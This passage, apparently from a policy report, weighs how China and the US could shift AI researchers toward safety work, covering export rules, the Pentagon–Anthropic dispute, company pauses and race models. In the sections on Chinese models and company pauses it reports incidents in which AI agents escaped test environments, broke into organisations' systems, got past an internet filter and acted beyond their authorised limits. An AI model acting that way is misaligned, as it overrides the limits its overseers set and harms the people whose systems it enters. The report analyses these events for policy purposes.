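Analysts disagree about how far Beijing already directs its developers. Johnson, writing for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, describes a mobilised sector in which ministries, laboratories and nominally private companies work towards goals the party has set. In a later article, the foundation goes further and argues that AGI has become a central aim of this effort. It cites BIGAI, AGI programmes in Beijing, Shanghai and Anhui, and Xi's call in April 2025 to "seize the decisive opportunity" in AI. On this account, the party treats advanced research and everyday uses as parts of one strategy.

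Other analysts see no concerted push for AGI and think Beijing mainly wants AI to raise productivity and revive a weak economy. The government's main plan for applying AI, published in August 2025, supports this view. It sets no date for building AGI, and its headline targets are for the rate at which people and businesses use AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030.

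Part of the disagreement comes from translation. The Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean general-purpose AI, which describes any modern chatbot. Some of Jamestown's examples look more like general-purpose AI. Anhui held a competition with more than 300 teams and offered subsidies to winners who set up in the province, and Inner Mongolia held one for more than 120 companies. Chinese provinces normally attract business this way, and it spreads money thinly, whereas China concentrated its hydrogen bomb work by merging its two theory groups.

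Jamestown's claims about China's intentions are better supported. Xi has called for breakthroughs in basic theory since 2018, and Alibaba's chief executive has said that the company's final goal is superintelligence. Beijing probably wants the most capable AI it can get, and supports many competing companies in the hope that some will build it, rather than running a single project with a single chain of command.

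The argument for mobilising China's researchers faces a problem on either reading. If Jamestown is right, the system for directing AI research already exists, but the party would have to turn it away from a goal it considers vital. If the sceptics are right, the party has no crash programme to abandon, but it would have to build much of that system during the critical period.

### Beijing's response to calls for a slowdown

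In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on American developers to slow frontier AI development so that safety measures could keep up. The Trump administration refused, partly on the grounds that China was not slowing down. The Chinese government also rejected a coordinated slowdown. China Daily, a state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal a "self-serving bid for profit", and the Global Times questioned his motives.

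Kendra Schaefer, who leads technology research at Trivium China, thinks Beijing takes AI risk seriously but will not accept that its own progress is the problem. As evidence of its concern, she points to the amount of regulation it is planning and to Chen's essay, which came out in the same weeks. Later that month, China agreed to a dialogue with Washington on "super intelligence", as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

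A government that refuses to slow AI development can still mobilise by adding safety researchers without holding back anyone else. But China has few experts to spare, and the engineers best able to work on alignment are often the ones building the next model. If the government will not accept any delay, it has to find safety researchers outside the teams building those models.

### The draft export rules

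On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed new limits on exports of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. Six of the 23 would be banned from export and 17 would need a licence, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. The bans would cover AI tools for attacking critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems, and models trained on the country's most sensitive data.

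Developers of large models would need a licence to export a model's weights, source code and other core technology if the model passed any of three thresholds. ChinaTalk checked which Chinese models passed a threshold in October.

| Threshold | Chinese models that pass it |
|---|---|
| At least 10²⁶ calculations in training | None known |
| At least 2 trillion parameters | Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0, Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B |
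| Among the world's top ten for performance, usage, safety, training efficiency or similar measures | Depends on the ranking |

*Parameters* are the individual numbers that make up a model's weights. A model can have trillions of them and still fall far below the first threshold, because many Chinese models use only a small part of the network at a time. A common approximation is:

*calculations in training ≈ 6 × parameters in use at a time × tokens of training data*

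Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B has 2.4 trillion parameters, but the "A95B" in its name indicates that it uses about 95 billion at a time. To reach 10²⁶ calculations, Alibaba would have to train it on about 175 trillion tokens (short pieces of text), nearly five times the 36 trillion it reported for Qwen3 in 2025. The parameter threshold therefore covers models that a rule based only on computing power would miss. Companies can avoid the threshold by building slightly smaller models, though Alibaba plans larger ones, with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

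Safety is one of the measures in the top-ten rule, so a company whose model ranked among the world's ten safest might need a licence to share its core technology abroad. The restricted technologies also include defensive tools, such as software that detects deepfakes or finds security flaws, according to *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a summary by the American law firm Akin.

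The ministries' rules would exempt technology that is already public through open release or academic papers, and new open-source releases might qualify for automatic licences. A Chinese team that published a safety method would therefore avoid the long secrecy that surrounded artemisinin. Foreign customers could keep using restricted models through apps and online services, but installing one on servers abroad would count as an export. ChinaTalk points out that the exemption gives companies a reason to rush to release large models before the rules take effect, which could mean less testing.

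A commerce ministry spokesperson said the export rules were meant to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. According to ChinaTalk, the controls on large models mainly protect intellectual property. Both motives may be real, but an export rule cannot protect anyone from a model that escapes human control inside China.

The consultation closed on 15 November, and Akin still described the rules as a proposal five days later. One part took effect immediately, on 16 October. Companies must now register with the commerce ministry before they transfer any of the listed technologies abroad, so Beijing knows who is sending what to whom.

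### Changes to Chinese models since the draft

Within about a month of the draft, several developers released models with weaker hacking abilities. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent removed some cyber functions from its Hy4 model and that Moonshot took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights.

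These changes are closer to redirected safety work than anything the exam restrictions required, because making a model worse at attacking computers while keeping it good at defending them takes engineering skill. If the draft prompted the work, Beijing got private companies to do it without a budget, a new institute or even a final rule.

But the companies had other reasons to act. In October the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. Kimi K3 had broken out of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, and American developers had been restricting their most capable hacking models for months. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, reviewed the security of its GLM-5.3 model before releasing it in August, two months before the draft. Outsiders also have little evidence of how well the new limits work. People who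 download a model's weights can often retrain it to recover abilities the developer tried to remove.

Withholding the weights, as Alibaba did, protects better against this, but it stops independent researchers from examining the full model. Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs who helped launch CnAISDA, argued in 2025 that open models were easier to misuse but made problems easier to find. If more companies follow Alibaba, China will depend more on its own regulators to find those problems.

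In early November an official at the state planning commission said the government was speeding up new safety standards and wanted developers to build in security from the start. A serious accident could lead the government to do much more. Schaefer thinks an accident might lead Beijing to restrict open models, but she expects it to withhold information about what happened, as it did over COVID-19. Chinese developers might then quickly get strict new orders, while developers elsewhere kept building models with the same fault.

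## The United States and its AI developers

The US government has weaker powers over its AI companies than China's does, but it used them forcefully in 2026. In February the defence secretary threatened to use a Cold War production law against Anthropic, and in June a letter from the commerce secretary led the company to take two models offline. Neither official was trying to increase safety research. The clearest shifts towards safety that year came from Anthropic and OpenAI, after their models had broken into other organisations' computers.

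### What the Defense Production Act can compel

The Defense Production Act, which helped COVID-19 vaccine makers get scarce supplies, became law in 1950, during the Korean War. According to AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026), the act lets the president make companies put government orders first, offer them loans and other incentives to produce more, and set up voluntary agreements with industry. These powers are meant for national defence, but presidents have interpreted that broadly, using them to keep gas and electricity flowing to California, send bottled water and housing to Puerto Rico after a hurricane, and relieve a baby formula shortage.

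An official puts an order first by giving it a *priority rating*, either DO or DX. The company must normally accept a rated order and fill it before its unrated ones, and DX orders go ahead of DO orders. The company also passes the rating on to its own suppliers, so a factory making army radios can get its parts early. But a company may refuse an order for something it does not supply, or from a customer who will not meet its usual terms of sale.

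Ratings would therefore be more useful for getting a safety programme equipment than for getting it research. The government could use them to get chips, or time in a data centre, ahead of commercial customers. If it placed a rated order for alignment research, a developer could reply that it sells access to models and does not do research for customers. Even a company that accepted the order might make little effort, because a rating only determines whose work comes first.

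The Act's other powers might work better. The government could pay companies to build secure test facilities. Companies that join a voluntary agreement under the Act also get a defence against antitrust claims, so rival developers could share reports of dangerous behaviour with less fear of prosecution. Officials had to negotiate such protection specially for the penicillin makers.

President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the Defense Production Act to make developers share the results of safety tests with the government. The order did not require any company to do more research, and President Trump revoked it at the start of his second term.

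### The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

The Trump administration later threatened to use the same law to remove Anthropic's safeguards on its AI model, Claude. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Defense Department and was the first company to put its AI on the department's classified networks. It refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The department said it wanted neither, but insisted on being free to use Claude for any lawful purpose.

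Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5:01 p.m. on Friday 27 February 2026 to agree. Copp and Duncan, in *Hegseth threatens to force AI firm to share tech, escalating Anthropic standoff*, quote a senior official saying that Hegseth would otherwise invoke the Act, "compelling them to be used by the Pentagon". Hegseth also threatened to declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label that officials usually reserve for companies linked to foreign adversaries. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that the military needed Claude and the second that it could not use Claude safely.

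Joel Dodge, a lawyer at Vanderbilt University, told AP that no government had ever used the Act to dictate a company's terms of service or make it produce something it considered unsafe. Business Today's *Trump vs Anthropic* adds that the law has traditionally dealt with production and supply, and that a company can challenge an order in court. These doubts also apply to using the Act for safety. A court that rejected an order to remove safeguards would have reason to reject an order to add them, since both would change how a product works.

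Anthropic refused, and Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its tools. In March Hegseth applied the supply-chain label, reportedly its first public use against an American company (News Anyway, *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks*, 2026). He did not invoke the Act. Anthropic sued in two courts and won a temporary block in one, but in September an appeals court upheld the ban on military contracts (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). By then the Pentagon's technology chief had said that 90 per cent of the department's classified AI work had left Anthropic (Constantin, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*, 2026).

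The government easily replaced its supplier. In May the Pentagon had announced agreements with eight AI companies for its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). But the government could not make Anthropic give way, probably in part because the contract was small for a company that by June was reportedly seeking a valuation of more than $1.7 trillion. A future government that tried to buy more safety work through defence contracts would have the same problem unless it spent far more.

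### The export-control order of June 2026

Export law proved much stronger. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, could use its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so Anthropic took both offline. The department feared that users could bypass the models' safeguards. A partner company, which CNN identified as Amazon, had found a way to do so with Fable 5, although Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was (NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026)).

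Two weeks later the government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Neither side explained what had changed in the model, so outsiders cannot tell whether the interruption made it safer.

OpenAI agreed to a similar request without being ordered to, and limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea but that he disliked "the government picking the customers", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

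So the US government, like China's, can get a company to withdraw a model within days. Advocates of a centralised state who expect American officials to do nothing when a model looks dangerous need to explain this case. But the order restricted access only to two finished models, and Anthropic could go on training others. It was also a clumsy safety measure, because it denied access to Anthropic's own foreign employees, who presumably included some of the people best able to fix the flaw.

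### The AGI programme and the Genesis Mission

The boldest official proposal for using these powers came from the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, a panel that advises Congress. In November 2024 it recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to race to acquire AGI. The government would sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defence secretary would give the AI industry's supplies a DX rating. This would have been a very large mobilisation, but the recommendation did not mention safety research.

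In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) proposed a public, civilian programme modelled on the Apollo moon landings. Chessen is a former diplomat, and Martell was the Pentagon's first chief AI officer. Safety and security research is one of the programme's seven aims. They want the government to protect models from theft, prevent serious accidents and test for threats to national security, and also to fund technical approaches that companies neglect. They argue that preventing accidents would keep the public's trust and so encourage people to adopt AI.

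That would improve on the commission's plan, but safety would have to share a budget with six other areas, including AI education, new power stations and a national data system. Unlike alignment research, those three have obvious beneficiaries in every congressional district, so the programme could easily spend most of its money on areas other than safety.

Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025 to speed up science with AI. The Energy Department leads it. TRT World describes a platform that connects the national laboratories' supercomputers with secure cloud services, AI agents and the government's scientific data. The order gave the department 90 days to list the computing power available to it and 120 days to choose the first datasets and models. The order's safety requirements mainly concern security. The platform must meet federal standards for classified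 information, supply chains and cybersecurity, according to Ballotpedia's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025).

None of this funds research into whether AI does what its makers intend, but the mission would make a later shift to such research easier. Hammond wanted the government to own secure data centres where outside scientists could study dangerous models. The Energy Department already runs some of the world's largest supercomputers under tight security, and once it has joined them into one platform, a president could reserve part of it for safety work without building new facilities.

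A smaller measure comes closer to redirecting research. In an executive order reproduced in ETO AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, Trump told the budget office to look for existing grant money that could go to developers of AI that finds software flaws. The order also set up a voluntary clearinghouse to check such flaws and get them repaired. The grants would support security, the part of safety work where results are easiest to judge, but they depend on what money other programmes can spare.

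### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed an accord with Trump that calls AI "super intelligence", the administration's preferred name for it. The companies promised to set up internal controls that monitor what their models can do, create teams to run the controls, have an independent committee oversee the teams, and work with outside auditors (iDNES.cz, *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, 2026).

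Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary, and VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, notes that it specifies no penalties. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice-president, JD Vance, praised the choice to work with AI companies rather than regulate them. David Robinson, a former leader of OpenAI's safety team, objected that self-regulation "is no substitute for hard law".

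The accord became more specific on 3 December, when the six companies met officials and agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year. They also agreed to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and would aim to have the independent board committees meet by that date. The controls are to monitor alignment in critical areas and prevent models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

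This is the closest the federal government came in 2026 to getting developers to assign staff to safety, but it set no minimum team size. A company with thousands of employees could comply by appointing a few people who already did similar work. Each company also chooses and pays its own auditor. American nuclear operators accept much tougher inspections from INPO, whose teams include people from rival plants.

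### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. The Force has 120 days to assess the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend a federal response. It has no regulatory authority of its own. According to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, its charter leaves risk management mainly to industry and limits the Force to existing powers. The administration can extend the Force's life or hand its functions to an agency.

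Unlike people who want a safety programme, Clayton sees falling behind foreign adversaries as the main danger. He said "the risk of not being first is high" because a lead would make the other risks easier to deal with. That holds only if the government uses some of the lead for safety work, the condition OscarD attached to an American lead.

The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October, which started a 120-day period that will end on 12 February 2027. The Force assigned the study of AI risk to Trump's science advisers and set up committees on incident reporting, critical infrastructure and law enforcement (CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*). It did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting. Around the same time, its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate delays in reporting incidents. Their first case was an Anthropic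 test model that had submitted visa applications, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026).

Any punishment would have to come from the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department. In November the Justice Department announced a task force to coordinate AI cases and work with Clayton's group. Under its founding memorandum, the task force is to concentrate on foreign agents, criminals and companies that misuse AI, and to advise on policies that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation" (National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*). Prosecutors can punish a company after its model has done harm, but they would struggle to make it fund research that might prevent further failures.

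The reporting system may be the most useful part. The Soviet nuclear ministry knew about the accident at Leningrad but did not tell the operators at Chernobyl. If American developers report their failures promptly and the Force passes the details on to other developers, the others can avoid repeating them. The White House has so far described only warnings to the government.

### Congress after the midterm elections

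Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. In one exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). Many were probably thinking of electricity bills, since voters also approved more than 40 local measures to restrict data centres.

The new members do not take their seats until January 2027, so for now they have only plans and demands. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Senate's commerce committee, wants enforceable federal safety standards, independent audits before release and compulsory incident reports. Leading House Democrats have asked five developers to tell Congress about safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them (National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*). Others want to go much further. The day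 after the election, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence (MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*).

Trump can veto any of this. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, counts 56 Democratic senators and at least 250 Democrats in the House. If they all backed a bill, they would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, a delaying tactic that takes 60 votes to end. To override a veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 House Republicans.

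Wiblin suggests ways round the veto. Congress can pass measures with broad support in both parties, such as protection for whistleblowers, and can make company staff answer questions under oath. It can also attach provisions to bills that a president can hardly reject, such as the annual defence bill. Wiblin would use such a bill to fund the government's AI standards centre properly. This funding is the closest to mobilisation of all the ideas for the new Congress, because it would pay people to do safety work. Most of the others would make companies test, report or pay compensation, which could still lead them to hire safety staff.

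He doubts these measures will be enough, and guesses that only another incident as shocking as the Hugging Face attack would win over Trump or two-thirds of Congress. He therefore wants people to draft good laws now, while they have time to think. The Soviet reactor repairs support this advice, because engineers had mostly worked them out before Chernobyl. But the next disaster may be much worse than the one reformers have in mind.

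### Pauses and staff moves without an order

The companies acted sooner than Congress. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused *reinforcement learning* for two weeks on the latest models it was preparing for release, as it announced on 18 August. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. According to its own account, *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI also held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Six days after that run began, it started to release its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, so the pause does not seem to have delayed OpenAI much.

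OpenAI stopped work again in September. On the 20th, an agent in a training run got past a filter meant to keep it off the internet and sent a question to an outside chatbot. OpenAI ended that run. By 25 September it had said it would also pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India said the chatbot incident prompted the pause, whereas the Associated Press pointed to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. A few days later Reuters reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

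On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. In a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted external tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. The pause did not cover all training.

Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. That is more than the 119 safety staff Glass.ai had found at the company in March, though Anthropic said that count was too low. The two figures also cover different kinds of work. The engineers did not become alignment researchers, and privacy and reliability work may do little to stop a model from acting against its makers. But they could probably learn the new work quickly, because they already knew the company's systems. Hill and colleagues' findings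 suggest that the pivot penalty is smallest for moves like this, to work close to what people did before.

No law required the companies to do this, although they had reason to worry about what the government might do next. Both acted within weeks of finding a serious problem, as fast as a state could expect to make them act. Their managers knew which training was risky and which engineers they could spare, information a federal official would have had to ask them for.

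But the companies also decided when each pause would end. OpenAI's broken promise to give a fifth of its computing power to safety shows how easily such decisions can change when a competitor gets ahead. A pause on its own only frees people and computers, which a company can use to prepare its next product. A government could add most by making the shift to safety work last, for example by requiring an independent inspector to approve the new safeguards before a company resumed training.

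### Automated alignment researchers

If AI agents can take over alignment research, as Leike hopes, a government could get more safety work by securing chips instead of moving researchers. The Defense Production Act is much better suited to securing chips than to directing scientists.

In August 2026 Anthropic tested *automated alignment researchers*, AI agents that carry out alignment research, on ten target failures and compared their work with that of 28 human researchers. That is a small sample for judging how good people are at alignment. If each person worked on one failure, there would be fewer than three per failure on average, and a single talented or careless researcher could change the result. The comparison also depends on how much time, computing power and prior experience each side had.

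Even a larger comparison would not test whether agents can notice a failure and judge that it matters, because whoever sets the target failure has already done both. Segrè's main contribution at Oak Ridge was to see a danger that nobody had asked him to look for. Agents that are excellent at correcting known failures could greatly increase the amount of that work being done without finding the failures that people have missed. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in its own models doing well, so independent researchers should repeat the experiment.

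Even good agents would need people to check their work. As a rough model:

*usable results per week = the smaller of (results the agents produce) and (results people can check)*

Suppose that 200 experts can each check two results a week. Then only 400 results a week are usable, even if AI agents produce 40,000. More chips would not help until the experts had better ways of checking results or could trust other AI systems to check some of them. If those systems were copies of the model that did the research, they might share its blind spots. A state that planned to mobilise computing power would therefore also need to train people years in advance.

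Controlling how companies use the chips would be difficult too. An inspector can measure how much electricity a data centre uses, but would find it harder to tell whether its agents are studying alignment or improving the next model, because much of the work looks alike. Agents that can do one can probably do the other. Wiblin sees growing evidence that AI could fully automate AI research and development as soon as 2027. If that happens, each developer will have to decide how to divide its agents between safety and capability, knowing that its rivals face the same choice.

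## What redirected effort does to a race

A developer that moves people and computers onto safety work may fall behind one that doesn't. If the developer that gets ahead is also the more careless one, a mobilisation could leave the world in more danger. Researchers have built simple models of races to work out when this might happen. The models help to show which facts the argument depends on, though they can't predict what Washington or Beijing will do.

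### Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model

The best-known model is the one that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) set out in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions cost speed, so a team's score is:

*score = c − s*

The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI is safe with probability s, and with probability 1 − s it causes a disaster that is equally bad for every team. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e, the *enmity*, measures how much the team minds losing. If e is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

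Suppose there are only two teams, they know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ (delta). The leader wants to be as safe as possible without giving the laggard a reason to overtake it.

1. If the leader's safety is s, the laggard can win only with a safety level below s − Δ.
2. If the laggard overtakes by the smallest possible margin, its AI is safe with a probability of almost s − Δ, so overtaking is worth about s − Δ to it.
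3. If the laggard lets the leader win, the leader succeeds with probability s, which is worth s(1 − e) to the laggard.
4. Overtaking pays only if s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s being greater than Δ/e.

The leader therefore chooses the highest level of safety that does not tempt the laggard:

*s = min(1, Δ/e)*

Here "min" means the smaller of the two numbers. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.6, s is 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. The laggard never overtakes the leader, but the leader cuts its precautions because it knows the laggard would be willing to cut its own.

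Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can make a race more dangerous. Suppose two teams' capabilities are each set at random between 0 and 1, and e is 1. The probability of disaster is 50 per cent if neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and 67 per cent if both know everything. Teams that discover they are almost equally capable take almost no precautions. In 2013 AI researchers had little idea how close they were to their goal, but today's developers publish test scores that show roughly who is ahead.

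### Adding the cost of safety

The purpose of mobilising researchers is to make safety cheaper. Armstrong and colleagues' model has no way to represent this, because one unit of safety always costs one unit of speed. The version below is this reference's own extension. It adds k, the speed that a team loses for each unit of safety:

*score = c − k × s*

To win, the laggard must now choose a safety level below s − Δ/k. The same four steps then give:

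*s = min(1, Δ/(k × e))*

*To regulate or not* (2019) already includes such a cost in its race model, where developers who act safely advance more slowly and also pay a fee that others avoid.

Suppose mobilisation halves k but lowers the mobilising side's capability by 0.1, because some of its engineers stop building more powerful models. The result depends on which side mobilises and how the other reacts.

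| Case | Lead Δ | Enmity e | Cost k | Safety s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody mobilises | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Leader mobilises, enmity unchanged | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Leader mobilises, laggard becomes fully hostile | 0.2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Leader mobilises but gets no usable results | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Laggard mobilises and shares its results | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| The same, but both sides become fully hostile | 0.4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.80 |

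When the leader mobilises, the safety gain is fairly robust to lost speed but not to a hostile reaction. If enmity stays at 0.6, the programme can cut the lead by up to half before safety drops below its original level. But once the lead has fallen to 0.2, safety drops below that level if enmity rises above 0.8.

The best results come when the laggard mobilises, because its loss of speed widens the leader's lead. This strengthens the case for mobilisation by a centralised state, since most people place China behind the United States. The laggard can gain too. At an enmity of 0.6, its expected payoff doubles from 0.2 to 0.4, because the leader's chance of success rises from even to certain. A laggard with an enmity of 1 gains nothing, however, and a government that refuses to slow down while behind, as Beijing did in September 2026, may be closer to 1.

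The table assumes that both sides get the cheaper method. If the leader pays k₁ and the laggard k₂, the formula becomes:

*s = min(1, Δ ÷ [k₁ − k₂(1 − e)])*

If a laggard mobilised and kept its method secret, safety would stay at 0.50, so all of the gain from a laggard's mobilisation comes from sharing. A leader, by contrast, could be completely safe if it kept the method secret and enmity stayed at 0.6, because the laggard could overtake it only by being reckless. This is a weak argument for secrecy because the model stops when the first team finishes, whereas a real laggard would probably go on to build its own AI without the safer method.

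### What the numbers depend on

All the numbers in the table are invented, and nobody has measured k or e for a real developer. The model also assumes that precautions always slow a team down, but some speed it up, since engineers can build faster with an AI model that follows instructions reliably. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) instead models developers as dividing their spending between safety and performance, which is closer to how a company sets its budget.

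Mobilisation might not reduce the lead at all if the state recruited from universities or other industries instead of from frontier developers. But those recruits would take longer to start contributing, and a safety method that arrived after the critical period would be useless.

The model assumes that teams calculate rationally. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which people played in pairs and repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the game would last. Unsafe choices brought faster progress and higher immediate rewards but added to the player's own risk, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the version of the game. Risk preferences alone did not explain the unsafe choices. Early choices, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind also mattered.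 Heads of state may not behave like volunteers in a game, but the finding suggests that a team that is behind in a real race might react more strongly than the model implies.

### When developers use safety to go faster

In the extended formula, making safety easier to achieve always helps if the lead and the enmity stay the same. Robert Trager and four colleagues reached a less reassuring result with a model in which developers can also use a safety breakthrough to build more powerful AI. Modeling Cooperation explains the model in *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* and worked with Trager to turn it into an interactive tool.

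In Trager's model, the more powerful a developer makes its AI, the less safe it can be. A breakthrough lets a developer achieve more safety at each level of performance. The developer can keep performance the same and become safer, but it may instead raise performance to beat its rivals and accept more risk, which is known as *risk compensation*. Cyclists who wear helmets may similarly ride less carefully, although the helmets usually still do some good. Competition strengthens risk compensation among AI developers, and in Trager's model this effect can cancel the whole safety benefit.

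Risk can even end up higher than before the breakthrough, but only if the new safety method works at every level of performance and a particular mathematical rule decides who wins. Modeling Cooperation calls this case "highly unlikely to apply in practice". The model therefore gives more reason to expect disappointing gains from mobilisation than to expect harm.

Risk compensation disappears when developers cannot practically make their AI any more powerful. When safety becomes easier to achieve, they cannot respond by speeding up, so the full benefit is lower risk. A small safety advance therefore helps most with reckless developers, who are already going as fast as they can. Moderately careful developers still have room to speed up, and only a large advance is sure to make them safer. A government that mobilised researchers could deal with this by also limiting how powerful the next models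 may be, but it would have to accept some of the delay that mobilisation was supposed to avoid.

*AI Safety: A Climb To Armageddon?* (2024) takes the worry further with the example of a climber who uses chalk for a better grip. The chalk lets her climb higher, so she falls further when she slips. Safety measures might likewise postpone an AI's first serious failure until the AI is powerful enough to do far more damage. This argument holds only if the failure is inevitable. The precautions are worth having if they might prevent it, or if people can use the extra time to prepare.

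### How much speed safety costs

The blogger Scott Alexander estimates in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that safety rules would add only 1 or 2 per cent to costs. He started with two non-profits that test AI models, guessing that their yearly budgets were $5 million and $15 million. A large company might pay $25 million for similar tests, about a thousandth of the $25–75 billion it might spend training a model of GPT-6's generation. People at AI companies told him that complexity, staffing and delays would make the true cost about ten times higher, or 1 per cent. He added another 1 per cent for measures that campaigners might ask for next, such as outside audits and checks on where chips are. An American lead of ten to one in computing power would then shrink to about 9.8 to one.

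*Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, a reply on another blog, objects that rules slow down everyone who has to work around them. Facebook's legal department has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, or 2.5 per cent, but the reply argues that the department slows the business by much more than 2.5 per cent. This is plausible, although the reply doesn't measure the delay either.

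If safety rules reduce the leader's lead by 2 per cent, s in the example falls from 0.50 to 0.49. Even if friction makes the loss ten times larger, s is still 0.40. The mobilisation in the table reduces the lead by a third. A government that wanted to keep its losses small could therefore begin with testing and audits.

Some safety work may protect a lead. Alexander notes that a data centre secure enough to hold a hostile AI also keeps out Chinese spies. Leads disappear quickly without such protection, and sometimes even with it. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months, and concludes that giving up safety for an advantage that lasts months makes no sense. That is a good argument against abandoning rules to get ahead, but in Armstrong and colleagues' model a smaller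 gap also makes the leader less careful.

### Why rivals may mistake alignment research for capability research

A foreign government that hears of a large American or Chinese alignment programme has good reason to wonder what it is for. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), reducing the drawbacks of a safer design will typically mean improving its performance. For example, engineers might prefer a model that reasons in words people can read, and then work to make it perform as well as one that doesn't. To an outsider, this would look like a laboratory making its AI more capable.

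The two aims also overlap in what researchers measure. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) gives the example of truthfulness, which combines accuracy, honesty and calibration (being confident only when one is likely to be right). A team can make a model more truthful just by making it more accurate, which also makes it more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give the kind of answers people rate highly, began largely as alignment research and then helped make chatbots commercially successful.

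Governments find it easier to count missiles than to judge how capable an AI system is. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that measurements of AI are so imprecise that two countries may disagree about which is stronger. Each may then arm itself against what it fears the other has, even if neither wants a race.

A mobilising state can make the mistake less likely. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* recommends that safety researchers report their work's effect on capability as well as on safety. A government could favour projects with a large effect on safety and a small one on capability, such as work on honesty, and publish the results for both. It could also concentrate on security and testing, except for tests of how well AI can attack computers, which would look like preparation for war.

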